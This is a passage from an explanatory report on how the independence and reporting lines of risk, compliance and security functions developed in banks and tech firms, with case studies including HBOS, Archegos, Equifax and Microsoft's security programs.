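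Specialists inside the business are the hardest to assign to a line. Someone who sits with the lending team, checks its loan files and reports to the head of lending does second-line work but belongs to the first line. *Operational risk and the three lines of defence in UK financial institutions*, in the *Journal of Operational Risk*, found that the institutions it covered had no common understanding of the model. It also found several lines inside the first, labeled 1a and 1b. Turner has also come across lines 1.5 and 2b. The accounting firms' diagrams differ too, with PwC putting human resources in the first line and KPMG putting it in the second. According to the Risk.net editorial, firms also struggle to place information security.

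The Basel Committee had offered a compromise in 2005. Compliance staff could sit in a business unit and report to its managers if they also reported to the head of compliance on compliance matters. This lets the specialist hear about the two-rate loan while the team is still designing it. But the Committee did not specify which boss should decide the specialist's promotion, and if the head of lending does, reporting to the head of compliance as well may make little difference. A risk committee chair told Zhivitskaya that one of the biggest problems he had seen was a second line of defense that was not separate from the business "far enough up."

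### What the law added after 2008

The crisis gave regulators the chance to put some of these arrangements into law. In the UK, the Walker review of 2009 pressed banks to set up risk committees on their boards. Zhivitskaya saw the effect at a firm she observed in 2012. Its CRO had once reported only to the head of a business. He now reported both to the chief executive, who also chaired the board, and to the board's risk committee, which had a say in his pay. According to Zhivitskaya, discussions of a transaction had once considered only the expected return, but now they started from its risks. She observed only one firm and did not measure its losses, but this is evidence that a new reporting line can change how people make decisions.

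In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made large bank holding companies set up a risk committee of the board. The Federal Reserve's rules under the act also require a chief risk officer who reports to both that committee and the chief executive, so the chief executive can no longer choose to go without one. Statistical studies have examined whether having a chief risk officer reduces risk.

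The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, went further in 2014 with its "heightened standards" for large banks. These enforceable guidelines set out the three lines as front line units, independent risk management and internal audit. The OCC used the same categories against Citigroup in 2020. As Turner recounts, it fined the bank $400 million for failings that included a lack of clearly defined roles, and ordered it to write down who was responsible for managing risk in each unit. The bank's risk staff could not have obtained such an order from their own colleagues. Citigroup pledged to spend $1 billion to fix the failings.

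British reform focused on the responsibility of individual senior bankers. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards' *Changing banking for good* (2013) found that top bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Regulators already had to approve people for senior jobs, but the commission judged that this gave a "largely illusory impression" of control, because nobody had recorded who was responsible for what. It proposed assigning every key responsibility in a bank to a named senior person, who would remain responsible even after delegating the work.

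Lord Turnbull, a member of the commission, told the House of Lords that the plan would eliminate "the Macavity defence," named after T. S. Eliot's cat who is never at the scene of the crime (Parallel Parliament, *Banking*, 2013). Managers would no longer be able to plead that they had not known or had not been there. The commission also wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that after a successful case against a bank, the responsible manager would have to show that he had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the failure. It also proposed making reckless misconduct a criminal offense and letting banks hold back bonuses for up to ten years.

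NIESR's *Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards* noted that the government accepted the plan for senior managers. The Senior Managers Regime began in 2016. The reversed burden of proof never took effect, so regulators have to show that a manager failed to take reasonable steps. Even so, the regime helps the compliance officer with the two-rate loan. If she writes to the responsible executive that 15% of sampled calls left out the second rate, he can no longer claim that he did not know, and he puts himself at personal risk if he does nothing.

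The same fear can produce defensive behavior. Turner believes that under the regime, senior managers have prioritized clean audit reports. Managers are often judged on the number of findings in a report rather than on how well they handled risk overall, which sets the three lines against one another. A head of lending in that position has a reason to argue about the wording of a finding instead of calling the customers. Turner draws on her experience in the industry and gives no figures. In July 2025 the UK government began consulting on a lighter version of the regime.

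### The cap on Wells Fargo's growth

At the American bank Wells Fargo, employees under heavy sales quotas opened accounts in customers' names without their consent. They temporarily moved money into the accounts so they would count toward the quotas. The bank fired more than 5,300 people over the practice, and its chief executive blamed a small number of bad employees. Some employees who reported the misconduct had also lost their jobs. According to Turner's summary, an investigation for the board attributed the misconduct to the sales culture, the division leaders' great independence and executives' reluctance to question a sales model that seemed so successful.

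In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it had improved its governance and risk controls. The restriction, known as the asset cap, lasted until 2025.

An asset cap costs a bank more each year that the repairs remain unfinished, whereas the bank pays a fine once and its managers can treat it as a cost of doing business. A bank that would otherwise have grown by 5% a year gives up assets worth 5% of its original size in the first year and 41% by the seventh. Heads of revenue units who want to expand need the risk staff to succeed, because the cap will be lifted only once the controls work. Hickson and colleagues' theory would predict that the risk function gains power, since it now handles an uncertainty on which the whole company depends.

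The cap may have lasted so long because the repairs were difficult, because executives were slow even under this pressure, or because the Federal Reserve set a high standard. One bank's experience is not enough to tell these explanations apart, and the lifting of the cap does not prove that customers are safer. A risk function cannot impose such a cap itself and can at most warn executives that a regulator might.

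### Critics and defenders

The Parliamentary Commission, which had also investigated the collapse of the bank HBOS, found that the three lines system had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security" and owed some of its credibility to fashionable management theory. Rhizome's *Who's on first, what's on second, who's covering third?* quotes the passage. The commission accused banks more generally of building "Potemkin villages," structures that gave only the appearance of control. Executives who best understood the risks had sometimes lacked the status to speak up or had been cut off from the board. The commission therefore wanted the heads of risk, compliance and internal audit to have direct access to the board.

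The commission had good evidence that banks with risk and audit departments failed badly, but it is less clear how much of the failure was due to the three lines model. If a banker with more than ten years' experience had barely heard of the three lines by 2007, some banks may have adopted the vocabulary too late for it to have made much difference.

Davies and Zhivitskaya (2018), in *Three Lines of Defence*, raised a broader objection: banks in many countries had adopted the model although nobody had tested whether it worked. They also reported the argument that spreading responsibility over three groups makes each less accountable. In the loan example, the salespeople may take less care over the second rate because they expect compliance to catch mistakes, and the compliance officer may test fewer calls because audit will check later. Three careless checks can let through more bad sales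 than one careful check. If each of three groups independently misses half of the bad sales, one in eight gets through all three, compared with one in ten for a single group that misses a tenth.

*The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions* (2015), from the Financial Stability Institute, described weaknesses in each line. In Turner's summary of the paper, banks paid the first line for financial results, the second line lacked independence and expertise, and auditors sometimes examined the wrong areas. The paper proposed adding bank supervisors and external auditors as a fourth line. Opponents replied that a firm should not need its regulator to keep it within its own risk limits. Wells Fargo is a difficult case for these opponents, because when a bank's leaders defend the sales model, staff in all three lines ultimately work for the people they would have to challenge.

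Defenders of the model mostly blame its failures on how companies use it. Daisley, McGuire and colleagues argued in *Whose line is it anyway?*, a paper from the consultancy Oliver Wyman, that institutions adopt the model half-heartedly and get poor results. This may well be true of Citigroup, where the OCC found that basic responsibilities were unclear. But the argument can excuse any failure, because defenders can always say that a bank lacked commitment after it has a scandal. A fair test would define full adoption in advance, then compare banks that achieved it with those that did not.

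Others defend the model on more modest grounds. *Spotlight Review 3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), published by the financial markets standards body FMSB, called it "a force for good" for drawing attention to checks and balances, but conceded that it had contributed to siloed knowledge and disputed accountability. The IIA's *evolution reassessing our lines of defence* suggested that disputes over responsibility may be healthy, since people who disagree about who owns a risk need to discuss it. That is true while the bank is designing a loan, but once customers are complaining, the dispute mainly delays the remedy.

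In 2020 the IIA revised the model, dropping the word "defense" and renaming it the Three Lines Model. It wanted to emphasize creating value as well as protecting it, which answered critics who found the original too cautious. The new version consists of six principles and treats the lines as roles rather than organizational units. Firms may now blend the first and second lines, which the IIA had previously reserved for exceptional cases. Internal audit must remain independent of management, although the IIA adds that independence "does not imply isolation."

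The revision helps small firms and specialists who work inside a business unit. It also weakens the compliance officer's claim to independence, because it treats her work as part of management's job and reserves the strictest separation for the auditors. She could help write the sales script for the two-rate loan and later have to judge whether it was fair. Banks have less freedom than other companies to combine roles this way. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants, also prefers to think of the lines as activities, but it notes that financial regulators still push for sharply separate functions, with clear rules on how far each may rely on the others.

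## How the chief information security officer's role and rank developed

Most information security chiefs work inside the department whose projects they may have to delay, although the first did not start there. A bank's compliance chief, by contrast, is usually outside the business units whose sales she may have to refuse.

In 1994 hackers broke into the system that Citicorp's corporate customers used to move money between bank accounts. They illegally transferred around $11 million, according to SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations*, an interview with the security executive Steve Katz. The bank lost only $400,000 in the end. It had kept the break-in quiet, but the news came out when the FBI sought to extradite the main suspect. Citicorp's board told the chief executive to hire someone to prevent a repeat. Katz, who ran security at the bank Morgan Guaranty, took the job in 1995. ISC2, a professional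 association for security staff, credits him as the first person to hold the title of CISO.

Katz began by visiting Citicorp's 20 largest customers to explain what had happened and what the bank was doing about it. By his account, none left. Helping to keep large customers gave him standing from the start, because revenue units could value that work. He had also put security in business terms at Morgan, where he asked the directors to imagine the digits changing on a trader's screen and did not explain computer viruses to them. They approved $400,000 for antivirus software. At Citicorp, he went on to build a security staff of about 600 full-time and part-time employees.

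Katz also says that a chief information officer (CIO), the executive who runs a company's computer systems, once threatened to fire him for opposing a new system. Katz replied that he would speak to the board first, and that the CIO would then have to explain why he had refused Katz's advice. SecurityWeek warns that the story may not be true. Katz's reply would work only for a security chief who can reach the directors and can afford to lose the job.

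### Working for the chief information officer

Companies had CIOs more than a decade before they had CISOs. *From Humble Beginnings* (Vasquez, 2024) describes early security leaders as technical people, usually in the IT department, who managed login names, passwords and physical access. When companies gave these people grander titles, the easiest choice was to leave them under the CIO. This also had practical advantages. IANS's *What is the Ideal CISO Reporting Structure?* (2025) notes that IT departments are used to large budgets and have people who can manage big projects, a skill that may be hard to find elsewhere in the company.

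When the CISO reports to the CIO, her requests can conflict with his targets, because the chief executive judges him by the systems he delivers. Suppose the CIO has promised a new payment system by June, and the CISO wants six more weeks to test it. If he agrees, he will miss his target, but if he refuses, probably nothing will go wrong before his next review. He also sets her pay and can decide which of her findings reach the chief executive, so she has reason not to press the point. Fortune (2024) reported that the two jobs can also differ in scope, because a CISO may have to protect all of a company's technology while the CIO runs only its internal systems.

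Some companies had the chief information security officer (CISO) report to the chief executive rather than the chief information officer (CIO) when they created the post. Karanja and Rosso (2017), in *The Chief Information Security Officer*, searched press releases for firms that hired a CISO between 2010 and 2014 and found 55. Of the 35 people who filled new posts, 20 reported to the chief executive and six to the CIO. Of the 19 who took over existing posts, six reported to the chief executive and ten to the CIO. A difference this large would rarely occur by chance.

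Karanja and Rosso suggest that it is politically easier to create a post at a high level than to change whom an existing one reports to. The post may also lose rank once a crisis has passed. The retailers Target and Neiman Marcus both hired their first CISO after thieves stole customers' card data. Steve Martano, a recruiter quoted in Hunt Scanlon's *2026 Report Finds Executive-Level CISO Titles More Prevalent than Ever* (2026), says that some CISOs report to the chief executive only for a time after a breach. Karanja and Rosso did not follow any post from one holder to the next, so their study cannot show whether either explanation is correct. They also left out companies that hired a CISO without announcing it.

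Moving the CISO out of IT does not guarantee that senior executives will listen, either. At Equifax, the credit bureau that suffered a huge data theft in 2017, the security chief had reported to the chief legal officer.

### Rank, board access and tenure today

Most current figures on reporting lines come from companies that sell services to chief information security officers (CISOs) or recruit them. *2026 Report Finds Executive-Level CISO Titles More Prevalent than Ever* (Hildreth, 2026) reports a survey by IANS, an advisory firm, and Artico Search, a recruiter. Of the 662 CISOs who answered in 2025, 64% reported into IT. Only 11% reported to the chief executive, according to CSO Online's *It's time to rethink CISO reporting lines* (2026).

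Another recruiter got a very different result. In Heidrick & Struggles' *2025 Global Chief Information Security Officer Compensation Survey* (2026), 42% of the 371 security executives reported to the chief executive and 30% to a CIO or chief technology officer. The share reporting to the chief executive was three times as high as in the firm's survey a year earlier. Companies seldom reorganize that fast, so the increase seems more likely to come from a change in who answered.

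A third recruiter's results are closer to those of IANS. In Hitch Partners' *2026 Global CISO Leadership Report* (2026), which drew on more than 625 security executives, 16% of CISOs reported to the chief executive, apparently counting private companies only. Another 30% reported to a chief technology officer or head of engineering, and 22% to a CIO. In companies with fewer than 500 employees, 32% reported to the chief executive, compared with 3% in companies with more than 10,000. A CISO may therefore report to the chief executive only because the company is small.

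CISOs' titles have risen faster than their reporting lines have changed. Hunt Scanlon reports that the share of CISOs at large listed companies who hold executive titles grew from 34% in 2023 to 55% in 2025. But among executive-level CISOs at companies with over $1 billion in revenue, only 44% reported to someone outside IT. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISO Role Reaches “Inflexion Point” With Executive-Level Titles* points out that some small companies have a CISO who is an executive in name only.

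Most CISOs now have regular but brief access to the board. In IANS's *New Report Reveals Key Gaps in Board-CISO Strategic Dialogue on Cyber Risks* (2026), a study with Artico Search and the advisory firm The CAP Group, 95% of CISOs gave their boards regular updates. Sessions lasted roughly 30 minutes, so a CISO who presents every quarter gets about two hours a year with the directors. SecurityBrief US's *CISOs brief boards often but lack strategic influence* (2026) adds that only 15% took part in setting strategy and 10% influenced financial decisions. The study also reported that 30% of boards had a strong relationship with their CISO, but that figure represents about five people because only 17 directors were surveyed.

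The surveys are easy to misread. The software company Splunk first announced that 82% of CISOs reported directly to the chief executive, then corrected this in *The CISO Report* (2025) to 82% who "interact directly" with the chief executive. That is a much weaker claim, because someone else may decide their pay. The IANS announcement gave an average tenure of nine years, but Hunt Scanlon's fuller account shows that this was the total time respondents had spent as CISOs, often at several companies. Hitch Partners asked about the current job and found averages of 44 months at public companies and 36 at private ones. Respondents were still in those jobs, so the averages do not show how long CISOs stay in a job.

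### How risk acceptance works

A CISO who cannot stop a launch can often require someone to accept its risk in writing. At the software company whose new product would expose customer records, her staff describe the flaw, estimate how likely an attack is and what it would cost, and propose a repair that would take three weeks. The head of the product team can then delay the launch, limit the damage another way, such as by leaving out one feature, or accept the risk.

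Whoever accepts the risk of a security flaw in a product signs a form that describes the flaw, the possible harm, any temporary protection and the deadline for a fix. A careful company requires someone more senior to sign for a larger risk. The security team enters the form in a register and reviews it at the deadline, and the product goes on sale in the meantime.

Accepting the risk may be the right decision. Suppose a breach would cost the company $20 million and has a 5% chance of happening each year, for an expected cost of $1 million a year. Delaying the launch to repair the flaw would cost $600,000. If the team launches on time and repairs the flaw three weeks later, the expected cost of a breach during those weeks is about $58,000, far less than the cost of delay. If nobody ever repairs it, the expected cost exceeds that of the delay after about seven months. The expiry date on the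 risk acceptance therefore matters as much as the signature, and a new CISO who never saw the original flaw may have to enforce it.

The form records who chose the risk. It does not make the product safer, and it stops a launch only if company policy requires a signature. Even then, the product head needs only to find a manager senior enough to sign, whereas a failed drug batch cannot be released no matter who signs.

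A signature can still change a decision, because the product head may reconsider when he sees his own name beside a $20 million loss. The effect is weaker if he expects to change jobs before any loss occurs, or if managers sign so many forms that they stop reading them. He is also accepting a risk on behalf of customers whose records may leak, without their agreement.

### Rules that require a named security head

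Financial companies have less freedom to leave the post empty. In 2017, New York's financial regulator introduced Part 500, a regulation that requires most of the banks, insurers and other firms the regulator licenses to appoint a CISO. The CISO must report to the board in writing at least once a year. Since a 2023 amendment, the CISO and the company's highest-ranking executive must both sign its annual statement on whether it has complied, so an executive who ignored the CISO's written warnings would have to reconsider them before signing.

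The federal Safeguards Rule covers financial businesses outside banking, such as mortgage brokers. A 2021 revision requires each business to name a "Qualified Individual" to run its security program. Except at small firms, this person must also report to the directors in writing every year. The business may hire a contractor for the role but remains responsible for the result.

Neither rule requires the CISO to report to the chief executive or authorizes her to stop a product. But both require multi-factor authentication, such as a code in addition to a password, unless the CISO approves an equivalent protection in writing. A product manager who wants this exception has to persuade the CISO and cannot sign it himself, which brings her closer to release authority than an ordinary risk acceptance does.

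### Joe Sullivan and Tim Brown

Two American cases made security chiefs worry about their own liability. The first was against Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer from 2015 to 2017 (FindLaw, *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan*). In 2016, while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Uber's security after an earlier breach, hackers stole the personal details of 57 million people from the company. Sullivan did not tell the commission about the theft. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a program meant for researchers who report flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data.

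A jury convicted Joe Sullivan, a former Uber cyber executive, of obstruction and of misprision, the crime of concealing a felony. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation in 2023, according to *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*, a news report posted by the blogger Dissent (2025). The Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the conviction in *USA v. Sullivan* (2025) and later refused to rehear the case. In 2026, Sullivan asked the Supreme Court to review the jury instructions.

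The second case followed an attack that SolarWinds, a software company, disclosed in 2020. Hackers had used the company's product updates to get into its customers' networks. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Tim Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's security. In July 2024 the court dismissed most of the claims but let a narrow set of fraud claims about cybersecurity disclosures proceed (Parker Poe, *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action*, 2025).

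In July 2025 the SEC, SolarWinds and its CISO, Timothy G. Brown, told the court that they had settled in principle, according to McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025). In November the SEC dropped the case and cannot bring the same claims again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) says only that the agency acted "in the exercise of its discretion." Jones Day's *SEC Dismisses Remaining SolarWinds Claims* (2025) suggests that the SEC may now take a milder approach to such cases.

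Some people think liability gives CISOs leverage. If a chief executive wants to keep a breach from a regulator, the CISO can point to Sullivan's conviction and refuse. She may well need that argument, since 21% of the CISOs in Splunk's 2025 survey said that someone had pressured them not to report a compliance issue. In the same survey, 59% said they would become whistleblowers if their company ignored compliance requirements, though some of them might not follow through.

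Others think that liability makes the security chief a scapegoat. She may be held liable for a product she had no power to delay, while the manager who launched it keeps his bonus. In the Uber case, prosecutors charged no other executive. Hitch Partners found that 36% of security chiefs at private companies and 20% at public ones had no executive liability coverage. In Splunk's *The CISO Report* (2026), 78% of 650 CISOs were concerned about their personal liability, up from 56% a year earlier.

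The SolarWinds case also made industry leaders worry that the SEC would use honest internal risk assessments against the people who wrote them, according to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*. A CISO with this fear will put fewer warnings in writing, so her directors will learn less and the company will have fewer of the documents that risk acceptance depends on.

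The argument that personal liability gives a CISO leverage is stronger for disclosure than for product decisions. The jury convicted Sullivan over what he concealed, and a CISO does not need a veto to refuse to conceal something. Liability helps her far less when she wants three more weeks to fix a flaw, because the manager who can grant the time does not share her risk. British banking reform addressed this problem by making senior business managers personally accountable too.

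### Microsoft's two security programs

Microsoft resembles an AI company more closely than a bank or a drug factory does. It competes to ship software quickly, regulators do not approve each release, and one flaw can harm customers worldwide. Its leaders have twice promised to put security ahead of new features, both times after damaging attacks.

In 2001 the Code Red and Nimda worms spread through Microsoft's web server software. In January 2002 Bill Gates, then the company's chairman, told employees in a memo to choose security whenever it conflicted with adding features. In February Microsoft halted work on new Windows features, and thousands of engineers spent about two months in training and searching the existing code for flaws. No security officer could have ordered this, because it required leaders who were willing to delay a product.

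The security staff gained more lasting powers in 2004, when Microsoft made its Security Development Lifecycle mandatory for most products. Teams had to work out how an attacker might exploit a design, test the code and pass a final security review before release. Under the procedure Microsoft later published, if the security adviser and the product team could not reach a compromise, the adviser withheld approval. The team then had to fix the problem or ask senior executives to decide. Executives could overrule the adviser, but the product head could not accept the risk on his own authority.

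Microsoft's engineers reported fewer serious security bulletins for Windows Server 2003 than for its predecessor over a similar period after release. This is encouraging, but Microsoft did the counting, and the number of known flaws depends partly on how hard outsiders look. The review also missed a flaw, present in both the new server system and older versions of Windows, that the Blaster worm used to spread in August 2003.

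In 2014 Microsoft broke up the separate group that had led this work and moved its staff into other divisions. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at US government agencies. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion had been preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. There is no good way to tell whether breaking up the group contributed to these failures.

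Microsoft launched the Secure Future Initiative in November 2023 and expanded it after the panel's report. The company placed deputy CISOs in its main product groups and formed them into a council under its CISO. The deputies' independence depends on who decides their pay and promotion, as it does for compliance officers in a bank's business units.

Microsoft also tied part of its senior executives' pay to progress on security and added security to every employee's performance review. The effect on pay can be small. Chief executive Satya Nadella asked the board to cut his cash bonus for the 2024 financial year because of the security failures, but his total pay rose, since most of it came in stock.

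Microsoft measured the results itself. Its progress reports from 2024 and 2025 describe completed work, such as removing unused accounts, moving signing keys into better-protected hardware and training employees. These repairs are sensible, but listing them does not show how many attacks they prevented. In July 2025 hackers broke into SharePoint servers, which organizations use to share documents, through flaws that Microsoft's first patches had not fully closed. This breach alone does not prove that the initiative failed, and an outside review would be better evidence of whether it worked. The Cyber Safety Review Board was the obvious body to conduct one, but the US government had dismissed its members in January 2025.

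## What official inquiries found when risk functions were overruled or ignored

After a serious failure, investigators can read a company's minutes and emails and question the people who wrote them. The resulting reports help answer the question, left open by Landier and colleagues' model, about whether executives side with the people who earn the money. Executives often did, but open clashes were less common than one might expect. Most risk staff kept their formal rights, and some agreed to the decisions that later did the damage.

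### HBOS

HBOS was Britain's largest mortgage lender, formed in 2001 when the Halifax merged with Bank of Scotland. On October 1, 2008, it was running out of cash and asked the Bank of England for emergency funds. The most detailed account of its collapse is *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), by the FCA and PRA, the two regulators that had replaced the FSA. They blamed rapid growth, heavy lending on commercial property and too much borrowing from financial markets.

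The bank's central risk department, Group Risk, had seen parts of the problem. In May 2005 it gave the board two papers questioning whether the Irish business had the credit knowledge, staff and systems to support its growth. In a third paper, the chief executive of the Irish business assured the directors that the business had already taken steps to manage the risk. The FCA and PRA thought the contradiction should have prompted some challenge.

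A year later, risk staff warned that lending growth in Ireland might be hiding bad loans. Borrowers seldom fall behind on new loans right away, so new lending lowers the arrears rate at first. If borrowers are behind on 5 million out of 100 million in older loans, the arrears rate is 5%. It drops to 2.5% as soon as the bank lends another 100 million.

Group Risk knew much less about the bank as a whole. In May 2006 a risk committee asked for HBOS's total exposure to property, and several businesses could not supply their figures. The July figures still had many gaps. The committee sent them to the chief executive and the finance director for use in annual planning, but the next business plan contained no strategy for improving the data.

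Group Risk's formal job was to recommend policies and limits, monitor whether the divisions complied, and add up their risks. Its head reported to the chief executive and sat on the executive committee, a higher rank than most CISOs have. But the department could not veto any decision, and Jo Dawson, the first group risk director, told the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards that the role "was not an authority, it was an influence."

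HBOS's divisions largely ran themselves. Each had its own risk staff, whose pay depended on the division's results, and until November 2007 each set its own appetite for risk. When lending to an industry reached its limit, the bank typically raised the limit. In practice, the heads of the Corporate and International divisions approved large loans in each other's division. Group Risk later checked a sample of loans to see whether the lenders had followed the approval process. Internal auditors did not assess the lending decisions either, because they believed that Group Risk or the business had the necessary expertise. HBOS had all three lines of defense, yet hardly anyone independent of the lenders was judging whether the loans were good.

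Three people served as group risk director in less than four years, and none stayed longer than 18 months. The first, Dawson, came from sales, her successor had no experience in risk, and the third had little experience with credit risk. By the end of 2005, the three most senior and best qualified risk managers had left the bank. James Crosby, then the chief executive, told the FSA that Dawson had every reason to do well because she could use the job as "a launch pad for a more senior role." The prospect of promotion also gave her a reason to avoid making enemies among her future executive colleagues.

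Choosing a risk director from the business can make sense, because she knows how it works and may already be respected there. The accounting firm KPMG concluded in 2005 that the director did not need deep technical skills if specialists supported her. Dawson said she had a strong team and had recruited outside technical help. The FCA and PRA still thought the departures must have reduced the department's expertise and authority, and that HBOS moved its risk directors on just as they were becoming useful.

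One of the managers who left was Paul Moore, the head of regulatory risk. He claimed that HBOS had dismissed him for doing his job well, and that its retail division resisted challenge. HBOS hired KPMG, its own auditor, to investigate. KPMG found no evidence that he was dismissed for doing his job well, and concluded that his poor relationships with important colleagues were a key factor in his dismissal. Non-executive directors had criticized him strongly. The FCA and PRA considered the review thorough but thought KPMG was an inappropriate choice. Moore had not objected to that choice at the outset. KPMG's finding is also hard to interpret, because he could have had poor relationships because he was bad at the job or because he kept raising unwelcome objections.

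The most powerful lenders were in the Corporate division, whose head, Peter Cummings, earned more than the chief executive in 2007. One unit, which financed company takeovers, produced 40% of the division's profits with 5% of its staff. A senior internal auditor said that only the unit's own staff really understood it, although its managing director disputed this. If the auditor was right, Aghion and Tirole's model would predict that the unit got its way, whatever rights Group Risk had.

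Cummings chaired his division's credit risk committee but attended only nine of its 34 meetings after the start of 2006. In January 2008 he told the board that the bank's commercial property lending had grown "very modestly" compared with that of its peers. Corporate's loans had grown by 22% in 2007. The FCA and PRA saw no evidence that anyone on the board challenged him.

The directors did not always receive a clear warning. Angela Smith, another of the risk managers who left, said that risk staff were under pressure to agree on a position with the divisions before meeting the non-executive directors. Dawson recalled that until early 2008, nearly every report on Corporate from Group Risk and internal audit had described a steadily improving business. Late that year, working-level risk staff had difficulty persuading senior managers, including the group risk director, that the bank should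 set aside more money for Corporate's bad loans.

The FSA had tried to strengthen Group Risk. In January 2004 it told HBOS to make sure the department could challenge every division, and it raised the bank's capital requirement from 9% to 9.5%. The accounting firm PwC then reviewed the bank's risk management and approved of it, on the condition that the central functions had "teeth." PwC's report does not mention any testing of how the bank had handled specific risks. The FSA withdrew the extra requirement in December 2004, the same month that Moore left, and did not review the risk framework in depth again before the collapse.

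Regulation also took up the department's time without giving it more power. Group Risk spent much of the next three years helping Corporate meet the conditions for using its own models to calculate capital under new international rules. In 2005 FSA supervisors told Dawson that a key test was whether her department could get the divisions "to stop doing things." They raised the department's lack of influence repeatedly into early 2006, but relied on regular meetings and did not investigate further.

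The FCA and PRA held the HBOS board ultimately responsible. They found that it lacked banking experience and had put growth ahead of risk, and that neither the directors nor the control functions had effectively challenged the executives. They also thought that the bank's risk framework had looked broadly suitable but that the bank had implemented it poorly.

### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Unlike HBOS's Group Risk, Credit Suisse had hard limits, daily figures and a contractual right to act on them. It still lost about $5.5 billion in March 2021, when Archegos Capital Management, which invested former hedge fund manager Bill Hwang's fortune, could not pay its debts. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which the law firm Paul, Weiss prepared for a committee of directors, explains how the bank let this happen.

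Archegos bet on shares through swaps with Credit Suisse. Under these contracts, the bank paid Archegos when a share rose, and Archegos paid the bank when it fell. Archegos deposited money, known as margin, to protect the bank in case Archegos could not pay. In 2019 Archegos pointed out that another bank required less margin, and Credit Suisse cut the standard margin on Archegos's swaps from an average of 20% to 7.5%. The deposit also stayed fixed in dollars, so if a $100 million position doubled, a $7.5 million deposit would cover only 3.75% of it.

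A risk unit inside the business and an independent credit risk department both monitored Archegos. The department set the client's limits, and the unit set its margins and was supposed to keep it within those limits. In February 2020 the head of the risk unit died, and the business replaced him with a manager who had handled sales and marketing to Archegos for several years.

By August 2020, one estimate of what the bank could lose if Archegos defaulted was almost $530 million, against a limit of $20 million. Staff discounted this figure because they distrusted a recent change in how the bank calculated it. But a second estimate, based on a severe stock market crash, had reached $828 million in July, against a limit of $250 million. The business asked to use a milder scenario called "Bad Week" instead. The credit risk department agreed, but even under that scenario Archegos was at nearly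 twice its limit.

Around that time, the credit risk analyst who covered Archegos told his supervisor that everyone he would trust "to have a backbone" had left the risk unit. The supervisor agreed that the unit was managing Archegos poorly. They raised this with the unit, which assured them it was making progress.

Credit Suisse had just set up a committee for this kind of problem, after another hedge fund cost it $214 million in March 2020. The bank had earned only $6.9 million from that fund over the whole relationship. The committee, which included senior executives, discussed Archegos at its first meeting in September, but it set no deadline for action and did not return to the subject for nearly six months.

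Early in 2021 the credit risk department downgraded Archegos's rating but recommended raising the first limit to $50 million. Its guidance allowed no more than $10 million for a client with the new rating. The department also doubled the second limit to $500 million. When it suggested asking for another $1 billion in margin, the business replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business." Archegos eventually put up $500 million, mostly by converting spare money it already held at the bank.

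Then the bank's software engineers calculated that applying the rules for Archegos's other account to its swaps would require an extra $3 billion in margin. The investigators found no evidence that the head of the risk unit shared this number with the credit risk department. He had an analyst devise less strict rules, which would have required $1.3 billion, and Archegos ignored the proposal. Between March 11 and 19 the bank paid Archegos $2.4 billion in spare margin, and both the risk unit and the credit risk department approved the payments. Archegos defaulted a week later.

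The investigators mainly blamed the business, but concluded that the credit risk department had enabled it. They thought the bank had controls but did not use them. It could have demanded more margin at three days' notice and never did, because it feared losing the client to a competitor. This resembles the race that Bouvard and Lee describe. The group's CRO did not recall hearing of Archegos until the evening of March 24, so her rank and her access to the directors did not help.

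According to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse claws back pay as it faults staff for Archegos*, the bank ousted nine executives, penalized 23 people in all and recovered about $70 million in pay. That is 1.3% of the bank's Archegos loss, which suggests that recovering pay after a disaster can make managers bear only a small share of the loss.

### TD Bank, Equifax and Cidra

A company can also weaken a risk function through its budget. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to failures in its anti-money-laundering program and to conspiring to launder money. The US Justice Department said that senior executives had imposed a "flat cost paradigm," which required that budgets not grow from year to year, even as the bank's profits and risks rose. Bank examiners and internal auditors had repeatedly raised concerns about how TD monitored transactions.

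US law requires a bank to run an anti-money-laundering program and put someone in charge of it, so TD's compliance staff had a clear legal mandate. But a mandate to look for suspicious payments does little without the staff and software to find them. The Justice Department found that from 2018 to early 2024, TD's automated system did not monitor 92% of its transactions by volume, worth about $18 trillion. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. Executives did not need to overrule a compliance officer about a suspicious customer if the bank never flagged the payments. TD agreed to pay about $3 billion to US authorities, and a regulator capped the size of its US banks. The Justice Department based its account on facts TD admitted in a negotiated plea, so no court tested whether a larger budget would have been enough.

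In March 2017, Equifax's security staff notified several hundred employees of a flaw in widely used web software and told them to install the fix within 48 hours. The IT department, which was under separate management, was responsible for installing it and missed a system that handled consumers' complaints. Hackers entered through that system in May and took the personal data of about 148 million people.

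In a December 2018 report, the majority staff of the US House Oversight Committee called the Equifax breach entirely preventable. Years before the breach, Equifax had moved its security chief from under the CIO to under the chief legal officer because the heads of IT and security at the time did not get along. The investigators found that this had left a gap in accountability between the people who set security policy and the people who ran the systems. A 2015 internal audit had found that the company relied on an honor system for installing software patches.

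Equifax complicates the case for moving the CISO out of IT. The move made the security chief more independent of the CIO but gave her no power over the staff who had to carry out her instructions. Her own department also missed the vulnerable system in its scans and had let a security certificate expire, which stopped a tool from detecting intruders for 19 months.

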